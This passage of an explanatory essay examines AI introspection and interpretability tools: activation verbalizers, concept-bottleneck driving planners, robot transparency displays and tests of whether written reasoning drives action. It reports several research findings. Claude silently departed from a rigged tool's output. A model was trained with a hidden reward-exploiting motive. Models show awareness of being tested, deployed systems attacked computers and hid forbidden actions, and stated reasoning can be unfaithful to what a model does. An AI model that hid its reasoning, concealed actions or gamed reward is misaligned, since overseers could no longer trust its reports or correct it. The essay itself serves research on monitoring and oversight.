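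Nobody can check these figures against what Claude really believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its suspicion and checked whether the measured rate changed. Adding activations associated with being tested raised the rate, and subtracting them lowered it. Rewriting test questions to look like normal requests left the rate the same or lower. These results make the measure useful for comparing tests, but the percentages depend on arbitrary choices such as the number of points sampled. In the blackmail test, the method detected suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in writing, because 50 sampled points can easily miss a short passage in a response of several thousand tokens.

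Another case resembles that of the agent that abandons its plan halfway through the billing job. Researchers gave Claude a sum and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method that traces the influence of features on the output supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception when Claude gave the answer, but not before, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to mislead anyone.

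Descriptions can also help investigators who don't know what they are looking for. Anthropic tested this on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scores AI responses. The motive showed up as dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI investigator with access to the verbalizer identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Investigators with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

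### Invented details

The verbalizer confabulates. Its description of the couplet, for example, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean royal history, it named a historical source that the passage did not mention.

Such errors are easy to find by comparing the description with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this systematically and found that broad claims, such as "this concerns Korean dynastic records", were true more often than names and quotations. Claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

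A claim about the model's reasoning is harder to check because there is no text to compare it with. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activations don't contain, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them. A probe is less prone to this error because it only computes a weighted sum.

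That may be good enough for an investigation lasting several days, but it would not help the passenger in the braking car, who has one explanation and no time to compare it with others.

### When the reader is a copy of the model

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, the model it describes. Taken together, the two meet the working definition of introspection. The description depends on the target's internal state, and adding activations associated with being tested changes the description in the expected direction. The verbalizer also receives none of the target's text, so it can't infer anything from what the target has written, as an agent reading its own transcript would.

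The target alone does not meet the definition. It produces the same activations whether or not a verbalizer is attached, and it receives no description of them unless someone feeds one back. Singh and colleagues require a second-order representation, meaning one of the system's own state, and the target may have none. The arrangement is closer to the car with a separate module that reads the planner's variables, except that here the variables have no labels and the module must learn what they mean.

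Because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, it has knowledge that an unrelated model would lack. In the hidden-motive experiment, some descriptions named the invented research study from which the target had learned its motive, even though the verbalizer's own training data contained nothing about the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training brought out knowledge the verbalizer had inherited from the target. This helps an auditor, because the knowledge is in the target, but a description that draws on inherited knowledge may not show what the target was using at that moment.

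Privileged access is doubtful too. Anyone with the target's weights could make the same copy and train the same reader, so the target has no advantage over its owner. Still, keeping the verbalizer separate from the target has a practical benefit. A model that had learned to deceive people might lie if asked directly, whereas the verbalizer is trained to write descriptions from which the activations can be recovered. The researchers suggest that it might therefore describe a deceptive target honestly, but they have not shown that it would.

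### Live monitoring and its cost

The amount of computation a reader needs mainly determines whether it can run while the machine is working. The estimates below assume a model with 7 billion weights and 4,000 activations per layer that does about one multiplication per weight to produce each token.

| Reader | Work for one layer at one token | Compared with producing one token |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 4,000 multiplications | Less than a millionth |
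| Sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features | 128 million multiplications | About 2% |
| Verbalizer | About 500 tokens of text | About 500 times as much |

A probe can therefore check every token or every control step, as some of the failure detectors do. Running a sparse autoencoder at one layer is practical, but each additional layer adds computation. The Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, also takes little computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning and still needs only one linear calculation per layer.

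Natural language autoencoders take far more computation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

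Speed is a separate obstacle. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token description takes five seconds, and the car's passenger may have opened the door by then. The billing agent could wait five seconds before deleting a table. An engineer could run a probe on every token and call the verbalizer only when the probe raised an alarm or the agent was about to do something irreversible, but a problem that the probe wasn't trained to detect could then pass unnoticed.

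Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to uses of this kind. It had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

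One of Lindsey's reasons is that monitors which read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that AI systems have already misbehaved outside the laboratory, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

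The team thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy white-box monitors, which inspect a model's activations directly. It judges that these monitors can catch problems other methods miss but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

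## Explanations built into the decision, and whether people can use them

Probes, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers are separate from the network they read, so what they find may play no part in the network's decision. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by adding a layer in which every number is labeled with a concept, such as "close to cyclist", and using only that layer's output as input to the rest of the network.

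Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck. A bird-recognition network built this way would first score a photograph for "red breast" and "short beak", then choose a species from those scores alone. A related design measures how closely the current case resembles each of a set of stored examples, called prototypes, and decides from those resemblances. Users can look at a prototype but have to guess which aspect of it mattered, while a concept has a name that doesn't show which examples the network learned it from.

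*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a concept layer on a real self-driving car. The team came from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026. Their system, the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), extends an earlier one that used prototypes.

### Replacing the planner's last step

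The planner in these tests doesn't receive camera images. It receives a symbolic description of the scene, *s*, which covers the other road users, the map and the route. It turns this into a path in four steps:

1. A scene encoder, *H*, converts the description into a list of numbers, *h*.
2. A generator, *G*, proposes candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A second encoder, *E*, combines *h* with each candidate path and produces a new list of numbers for that pair.
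4. A reward layer, *R*, reduces each of these lists to one number, *r*, which is higher the more closely the path resembles what a human driver would do.

The car follows the path with the highest reward. The researchers trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out from people's behaviour what reward they seem to be pursuing.

To build CW-Net, they removed the reward layer and put two new parts in its place, a concept classifier, *C*, and a new reward layer, *R′*, which receives only the classifier's scores:

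original planner: rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

CW-Net: r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

chosen path = the τᵢ with the largest r′ᵢ

The researchers trained only the two new parts, the classifier and the reward layer, and trained them together. The encoders and the generator kept their old weights, so the car went on proposing the same paths. The classifier learned to match labels for types of scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", while the reward layer learned to pick the path the original planner had picked. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples of driving scenes. As the car drives, a dashboard shows the concept scores for the chosen path as percentages.

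In simulation on nuPlan, a large public driving benchmark, Kenny and colleagues report that CW-Net's driving scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1%, though two error measures differed by 1.1% and 1.3%, both in CW-Net's favour. This is some evidence that a readable step need not make a machine worse at its job. However, the original planner had known weaknesses, such as pulling away from a stop. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes it as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, which gave the researchers some odd behaviour to explain.

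### A phantom vehicle and a row of parked cars

The researchers then drove the car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. At one spot, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver thought the cone was the cause, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, even though there was no vehicle ahead.

When the researchers took the cone away, the car stopped in the same place. They lined up the two runs in time and found that, on a standard measure of distance, the concept scores differed by 1.12 and the speeds by 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. In other tests too, the car tended to slow down when this score rose above 50%.

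Removing the cone ruled out the driver's theory. It is weaker evidence that the phantom vehicle explains the stop, because whatever made the car stop at that spot could also have raised the score. A more direct test would hold the score near zero and check whether the car drives on, much as Häon and colleagues altered neurons in the network controlling a robot arm while the arm moved. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that the planner is treating a scene as if it contained a stopped vehicle, but not why. They suggest combining concepts with prototypes, so that an engineer could see which training scenes the planner had matched.

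In another test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high, and cars were parked nearby. The driver manually drove the car further from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car moved off.

This test, however, used a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and its scores did not determine the path, so the classifier was closer to a probe. The evidence that the parked cars mattered comes from moving the car, not from the network's design.

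### What the concept scores can carry

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because, in the main design, the planner's decision depends only on the concept scores. Tomov contrasts them with explanations in ordinary language, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate. Unlike a probe, the design guarantees that information reaches the new reward layer only through the scores. But each score is a number with many decimal places, so it can carry much more information than the concept's name conveys.

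The formula for choosing a path shows that the scores must differ from path to path. The labels describe types of scene, so they are the same for every candidate path at a given moment. If the scores reflected only the type of scene, every candidate would get the same scores and the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing.

Some of this extra information may be harmless. A high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" might mean that this path, in this scene, resembles what drivers did in scenes with that label. But training rewards the new layers for copying the old planner's choices, so it favours scores that carry any useful information, whether or not it matches their labels. Kenny and colleagues' results are consistent with this, with 94% to 95% accuracy in ranking the paths but only 54% in classifying the concepts. A planner that depended on the concepts being right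 would probably have lost more of its skill.

Even without hidden information, a passenger could misread the dashboard. Suppose a much simpler reward layer used only two concepts:

reward = stopped-vehicle score + 5 × cyclist score

| Candidate path | Stopped-vehicle score | Cyclist score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.75 |
| Drive on | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.73 |

The car stops because of the cyclist score, even though the stopped-vehicle score slightly favours driving on. The dashboard shows 70% for a stopped vehicle and 1% for a cyclist, so a passenger would naturally conclude that the car stopped for a vehicle. These are the scores of the chosen path, but the car chose it by comparing them with the scores of the rejected path. A better explanation would compare the two paths, as Winikoff's rules do for the stairs and the lift.

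Engineers could test for hidden information by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and measuring how much worse the car drives. If the car could no longer choose sensible paths, the decimals contained information that the labels didn't describe. To find the deciding concept, engineers could change one score at a time and see which change reverses the choice.

CW-Net's explanations also apply only to the planner that contains it. The new reward layer learned to make the same choices as the old one, but two systems can make the same choice using different concepts. An engineer who removed CW-Net after testing couldn't assume that the old planner had been using CW-Net's concepts.

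### When most of the labels are wrong

In the 2024 tests, on driving data it had not trained on, the concept classifier flagged an average of 77% of the scenes that had a given feature (its recall), and an average of 23% of its flags were correct (its precision). If a single concept matched these averages, then for every 100 scenes that had the feature, the classifier would flag 77 of them, along with about 258 scenes that didn't have it.

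Precision was below average for the concepts that would matter most to a driver: 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle", 10% for "close to another vehicle", 3% for pedestrians and zero for cyclists. MIT News says the published system can identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results still show classification errors.

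An explanation with low precision can still be faithful. When the car stopped beside the cone, "approaching stopped vehicle" was false about the road but may have accurately described how the planner was treating it. A safety driver who reads the label as a description of the planner can use it to predict that the car will brake. But the wording suggests a description of the road, and a driver who looked for a stopped vehicle every time the label appeared would usually find none and might soon stop looking. A label such as "planner is treating this as a stopped vehicle" would be clumsier but less misleading.

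### The cyclist and the backup brakes

The car also met a cyclist on the track. In the first round of tests, it stopped safely every time, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver became aware of this, they grew more cautious and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

The researchers found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate set of hand-written safety rules had overruled it and stopped the car.

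This is the most useful result of the track tests, because the car's behaviour looked perfect and gave no hint of the fault. It also shows a limit on what CW-Net can explain. The car braked because of rules that CW-Net had no information about, so its scores could show that the planner was not responding to a cyclist, but not what had stopped the car. Tomov's statement that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it may hold for the planner's own choices, but it did not hold here.

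An error can also enter before the planner runs. If the perception system mistook a shadow for a child, the planner's description of the scene would include a child, and its concept scores might accurately reflect that description even though no child was there. The passenger would learn why the planner braked but not that the mistake began in perception. To explain the behavior of the whole car, engineers would need to record what each module passed on and which module's command reached the brakes. Luckcuck and colleagues' design, in which one component receives all the robot's information, is meant to make it possible to trace decisions this way. In the cyclist test, the driver would have learned more from one extra line on the dashboard, "safety rules have overridden the planner", than from the concept score.

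The low score was also ambiguous. The planner might have been ignoring the cyclist, or the classifier might just have been bad at naming cyclists. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the training method may not have suited such a rare category. The driver was right to be cautious, but the reason became clear only after an investigation.

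### Whether explanations correct people or just persuade them

To see whether other people would respond as the safety driver had, the researchers showed 120 people online a reconstruction of the three track situations. Half saw CW-Net's explanations and half saw generic ones. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken theory. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with generic ones, a difference of about one and a half standard deviations.

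That is a large effect, but the study measured agreement with a belief, and people may drop a belief just because a screen shows them another. In a fourth situation, which the researchers left out of the main results, the explanation also shifted people's answers, although the concept it named did not cause the car's behaviour. The participants apparently had no way to tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one. A car that gave made-up but plausible explanations might have done just as well in such a study.

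Prediction is a better test, because a false explanation should eventually lead people to expect the wrong thing. The version in *Nature* includes later online studies that tested prediction. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed responses from 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared CW-Net's concepts with a display of speed and steering. This is a more demanding comparison than a generic explanation, because speed and steering also help people predict what the car will do. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events.

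The 99-person study used recordings made on public roads while a person drove the car. It therefore extends the evidence to ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show how people would cope with an autonomous car making its own mistakes around them. The Rundown adds that nobody has established whether the system reduces crashes.

### Watching a robot's priorities

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, at the University of Bath, had earlier tested a much simpler display in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017). They used a small tracked robot called R5, which searches an area for people. It runs on a hand-written plan with six top-level goals, called drives, including roaming, avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors, detecting a human, and sleeping to save the battery. A higher-priority drive can interrupt a lower-priority one.

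The planning software sends a message whenever it runs part of the plan, and a display lights up the corresponding box on a diagram. By the working definition, the planner and display together introspect in real time. A programmer wrote both the plan and its labels, so naming the internal states is not a problem. This makes the system a cleaner case than CW-Net for asking whether a true and immediate report of a machine's internal state helps an ordinary person.

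In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half of them also saw the display. They then answered questions in their own words, such as what the robot was doing and why it stopped. A researcher who didn't know which video each person had seen marked three of the answers, each out of two points.

| | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanations (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
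| Thought they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| Thought the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 |

The display nearly doubled the accuracy of people's explanations, even though nobody had taught them to read it. But people without the display were almost as likely to think they understood the robot's objective. Many viewers credited the robot with far more complex aims and abilities than it had. A person who misunderstands a robot may therefore see no reason to ask for an explanation, which is an argument for showing some information all the time.

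Even with the display, viewers scored only 56% of the maximum on average. The display showed which drive was active, but viewers had to work out what had triggered it. The display was accurate, but it also made viewers more likely to say that the robot was thinking, even though its plan was a fixed set of rules.

In the second experiment, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol while the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. Again, those who saw the display gave significantly more accurate explanations. Designers can benefit too, because they also have difficulty working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them, as Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson point out in *Robot transparency*.

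### Trust that rises with the display

In a later study, also called *Improving Robot Transparency*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) showed the same kind of information in a phone app. When a user pointed the phone's camera at R5, the app displayed the robot's drives beside it on the screen. Among the 45 participants, those with the app found the robot livelier and friendlier. They were also more likely to say they would trust a similar robot in their home, but no more likely to feel safe putting a hand in front of R5.

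The robot was the same in both groups, so the app increased trust without making the robot more reliable. Whether this was over-trust depends on how well the robot would work in a home, which the study didn't test. The evidence is fairly weak, because only 40 people answered the question about trust. It was also one of many questions, so one or two differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

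An explanation helps people calibrate their trust if it lowers trust in a machine that is about to fail. The cyclist score did this for the safety driver. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) describes earlier work in which Mary Dzindolet and colleagues gave people feedback about the errors of an unreliable automated system. People then became better at judging when to rely on it. In both cases, the useful information was about failure. A display of active drives mostly shows a robot working normally, so it may give people less reason to doubt the robot.

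Expertise may matter as well. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that when an AI system helped people diagnose skin cancer, non-experts tended to follow its mistaken advice, while clinicians caught more of its errors. The finding concerns AI assistance in general, not just explanations, but a passenger who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" is in a similar position to the non-experts. Motional's safety driver could check the score against years of experience and, at the cone, against a second run.

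A display can also fail to build trust where trust is deserved. MIT Technology Review describes the researcher Upol Ehsan's ride in a self-driving car with a screen that showed the street as the car's software represented it. The screen made the ride feel stranger and did little to reassure. It showed what the software had detected but not why the car acted as it did, which led Ehsan to wonder what it would be like if a car could really explain itself.

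Designers also don't always want people to have an accurate picture of a robot. Theodorou and colleagues note that a companion robot for children might become less useful if its users could see how it worked. Wortham and Theodorou found in their research review, *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, that transparency has a complex relationship with trust and usefulness, particularly outside industry.

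### How much to show, and when

The Bath display worked with little detail. R5's plan has many levels, but viewers of the video saw mainly the six drives. Theodorou and colleagues warn that showing everything to everyone would overload people. They cite research by Joe Tullio and others in which people without technical training could grasp basic ideas about how a learning system works, but neither understood nor remembered raw sensor information. But an engineer looking for a faulty sensor needs the readings that would confuse a visitor. The phone app therefore starts with the drives and lets users tap one to see the steps beneath it.

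Speech can replace a screen if the report is short enough. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot say aloud which behaviours it was selecting, and found that this improved understanding about as much as a visual display did. But a reactive plan may run its elements thousands of times a minute, so a speaking robot has to leave out most of its decisions. Theodorou and colleagues doubt that sound alone could convey that much information.

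A robot can also save people's attention by speaking only when something is wrong. Theodorou and colleagues discuss a robot, built by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, that alerted people only when it detected that its own behaviour was unexpected. They object that this replaces one black box with another, since the robot may not detect its own mistakes. R5's display avoids this weakness because it shows the active drive whether or not the software has detected a problem. CW-Net's dashboard likewise showed the low cyclist score without any module having to detect a problem.

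A robot can also wait to explain itself until someone asks. Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, programmed the humanoid robot Pepper to choose its behaviour according to needs such as social contact and energy. If its behaviour puzzles someone, they can ask for a reason and then for more detail, and the robot traces the decision back through its records. In a laboratory trial, the prototype could give the explanations users requested. Waiting for a question spares people unwanted explanations, but they have to notice that they don't understand, and the Bath viewers often didn't notice.

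Research suggests that the best time for an explanation depends on its purpose. Stange and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot did better to explain undesirable behaviour after acting than before. Another, on a robot's arm movements, found that people preferred explanations at the time of the movement. These studies concern how people feel about a robot's behaviour, and a late explanation can still make an odd action more acceptable. But a driver who may have to take over needs the information before the car acts.

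The evidence that CW-Net meets this stricter deadline is incomplete. Its scores appear in real time, and at the cone the relevant score peaked before the car had stopped. But the driver still has to notice the score, understand it and decide what to do while watching the road. According to The Rundown, the project's web page says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a commercial version would have to avoid distracting them. The safety driver in the cyclist tests grew cautious over several runs and responded by starting the next run more slowly. That was soon enough to make later tests safer, but a passenger who first encounters the fault on a public road would have no earlier runs to learn from.

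## Written reasoning as a report of what an agent is doing

CW-Net can explain a decision only in concepts that its engineers chose in advance, whereas an agent that reasons in writing can use the full range of a language. Before acting, it writes a chain of thought, intermediate text that becomes part of the input for its next output. The agent copying the billing records might write, "The invoices table failed because two columns have different types. I'll change the type in the old database and try again." If that is the real reason for its next action, the engineer can read it before the agent changes the old database, without a probe or a verbalizer.

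An agent's written reasoning looks like introspection that comes as a by-product of autonomy. The agent writes because writing helps it do the job, and people can read the result in time to step in. The text also influences the action, since a language model computes each new token from everything before it. But the engineer's request and, in a robot, the camera image also influence the action, and either may determine it regardless of what the text contains.

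### Before, alongside or after the decision

Suppose a self-driving car writes "a child is stepping out, so I will brake" and then brakes. The decision may depend on the text, meaning the car would have driven on if the text had described a clear road. In that case, the text is like the stack frames that Smith's debugger reads, which are reliable because the program runs on them.

Alternatively, the image may determine the decision without the text affecting it. The sight of the child makes the network both write about a child and brake, but the car would have braked whatever the network wrote. Because the text and the braking will usually agree, this case is hard to distinguish from one in which the braking depends on the text. The difference appears when something unusual causes the braking, such as a reflection on the windscreen, because the text may not mention it.

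A language model can also write the reason for an action afterwards, from a log. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, built a system that does this for mobile robots. A recorder stores the robot's messages, and a filter discards irrelevant ones and links the rest. When somebody asks a question, a language model receives the relevant records and writes an answer. They tried it on navigation events such as cancelled goals, changed routes and avoided obstacles. They also put proofs of the records' integrity on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, so that an investigator can detect tampering.

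The narrator reconstructs a past event from records and has no access to the state that produced the decision, so its account is not introspection. If the records show only an obstacle followed by a new route, the narrator will probably attribute the new route to the obstacle, even if the planner was responding to a low battery. The blockchain can show that nobody altered the log, but the log may still omit the cause. People and a language model judged the explanations for qualities such as correctness and coherence, but they could easily rate a plausible guess highly.

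### Robots that write before they move

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) brought written reasoning to vision-language-action models in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained OpenVLA to restate its task, list a plan, pick the current subtask, choose a direction such as "move left", give the positions of its gripper and the objects in the image, and only then output a movement. On a real arm, this raised success from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera view and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. A version that wrote only about subtasks reached 48% with both views, so writing about what was in the image accounted for much of the gain.

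OpenVLA trained on recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. Researchers later gave Google's Gemini the instruction, a description of the scene and the recorded movements, and asked it for a plan and a short explanation of each step. OpenVLA learned from this text to write plausible reasons for other people's movements. The reasons it writes explain its own movements only if it uses them to decide how to move.

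The robot's written reasoning seemed to reflect what it was doing. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its text showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded 32% of the time by itself. Zawalski and colleagues then let a person interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall", had ChatGPT revise the robot's reasoning to match, and fed the revision back. Success rose to 80%. Even so, the researchers warn that the model could write one plan and follow another.

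Writing also slowed the robot down, because each step took 350 tokens instead of 7. Reusing the high-level parts of the text for five steps made it 24% faster. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, reported that robots usually make 1 to 1.2 decisions a second with text and more than 3.5 without. They tested whether the robot needed to write while acting. In one version, they removed the reasoning from some training examples and then ran the robot without reasoning. On a simulated benchmark, it succeeded about 90% of the time, as often as a robot that wrote out every step. On a real arm, full reasoning still worked best, but two text-free versions beat ordinary training and ran about three times as fast as the full version. Adding meaningless tokens didn't help, so extra computation alone doesn't explain why reasoning does. Much of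 the gain seems to come from what the network learns while training to produce the text.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and others, describes ERVLA, a robot model that was trained on reasoning for nearly a million recorded robot runs but normally acts without writing anything. The researchers also tested the older design, in which the model writes its reasons before its movements. Adding more training data eventually made that design perform worse, because mistakes in the text carried over into the movements. On real robots, ERVLA completed 55% of trials, compared with 24% for a model that wrote before moving, although the two also differed in other ways.

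A more direct comparison is between a robot that normally writes and the same robot with its text removed. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *When Reasoning Helps Action* using DeepThinkVLA, which writes a passage before every ten movements. Over the same 100 simulated attempts, it succeeded 86 times with its own text and 91 times with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

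| Model and test | Never trained on reasoning | Trained on it, acts without it | Trained on it, writes while acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, real arm, familiar view | 44% | – | 66% |
| OpenVLA, real arm, unfamiliar view | 30% | – | 64% |
| ERVLA, LIBERO-Plus simulation | 70.8% | 86.9% | – |
| ERVLA, VLABench simulation | 40.9% | 53.2% | – |
| DeepThinkVLA, simulation | – | 91% | 86% |

Success rates can't be compared across rows, but within each row, training on written reasons helped wherever researchers tested it. The evidence that writing reasons during the task helps is weaker. This is a problem for introspection, because a robot that was trained on reasons but no longer writes them leaves people nothing to read. ERVLA can still write its reasons if the text is switched back on, but those reasons may not explain what it does when the text is off.

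### Planting a cue

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the decision. One way to test this is to plant a cue that changes a model's answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In the best-known early result, Turpin and colleagues (2023) shifted language models' answers by up to 36% using cues that the reasoning never mentioned, according to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In a more recent experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude did not mention its reason for choosing even numbers.

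A planted cue is useful because the experimenter knows one real cause of the decision in advance. But it tests only whether the written reasoning mentions that cause, and no explanation lists every influence on a decision. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) notes recent warnings that leaving out an influence doesn't settle whether the reasoning as a whole is faithful.

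Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tested driving models by using an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 road scenes. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia, responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its planned path in 15.4%. In only 4.6% were both appropriate and the path consistent with the stated reason. When a cyclist fell in front of the car, the model wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. None of the models had been trained on generated images, so these rates probably understate how well they handle real hazards.

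Manalu and colleagues did the reverse and erased from the image the object that a model had given as its reason. The new text never cited the missing object, which shows that the text depends on the image. But the new path didn't always match the new text.

### Editing the text

To find out whether an action depends on the text, researchers can leave the image alone and rewrite the reasoning. Any rewording might disturb a network slightly, so Manalu and colleagues first measured how far the planned path moved after a harmless paraphrase, and subtracted that. They then compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras:

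relative effect = (shift after edit − shift after paraphrase) ÷ shift after blanking the cameras

Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the effect of rewriting the decision was about 19% as large. The researchers also checked how often the path ended on the side, left or right, named in the model's unedited text.

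| Model | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | About 0% | 7% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | About 0% | 71 of 155 scenes |

The percentages do not measure the text's share of the decision, because even a model that followed its text perfectly might score well below 100%. Going left around a truck instead of right should change a path much less than losing all sight of the road. Comparing the columns is more informative. AutoVLA nearly always goes the way its text indicates, but rewriting the decision in the text changes its path less than deleting the text does. This would happen if the text merely accompanied the decision.

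Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its path changes with the meaning of the text, but its stated direction predicts where it goes no better than chance, and the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" are one centimetre apart. This is possibly because the text mostly affects the car's speed, since many of the edits changed whether it should brake or accelerate.

Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, found further evidence for this in a driving simulator. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text about a stopped car. After 5.9 seconds, the car Alpamayo was driving was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. With a pedestrian near the kerb, the car always stopped when the reasoning was unedited, but it hit the pedestrian in all four trials when the researchers substituted text about a clear road. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the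 lane. The simulator's images differ from the real footage on which Alpamayo trained, which probably weakened its vision, so the researchers treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

ORION's text influenced its driving, but not through its meaning. The text had looked more trustworthy in the same simulator, because its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold speed agreed with the driving at least 74% of the time in every type of scene. One passage made ORION plan to travel 0.44 metres less over the next three seconds. Shuffling the passage's words into nonsense still cut the planned distance by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the reduction.

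### The same model, with different results

Editing tests can produce different results even for one model. Karnik and colleagues compared DeepThinkVLA's stated intentions to grasp or release with what its gripper did next. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may not contradict the stated intention, because a robot can intend to grasp something it hasn't yet reached. But the model succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts with correct text and 90 with gibberish, so the accuracy of the text made no visible difference to its success.

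Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a large effect in the same model. They corrupted its instruction, for instance by changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and then supplied the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction. This raised success by 47.8 percentage points, though success remained 38 points below normal. In their tests, ten tasks were possible in the same scene, and the supplied text was the only input that still identified the right one. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact and used a wider mix of tasks, in many of which the robot could work out much of what to do from the scene. The text seems to matter most when the robot can't get the same information elsewhere.

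The Alpamayo results fit this explanation. The text could override a pedestrian at the edge of the road but not a car blocking the lane. In a single scene tested in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), replacing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions did not change its path. A model's path can therefore depend on its text in one scene but not in the next, and a passenger cannot tell when it does.

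### Correct about the road, or correct about the car

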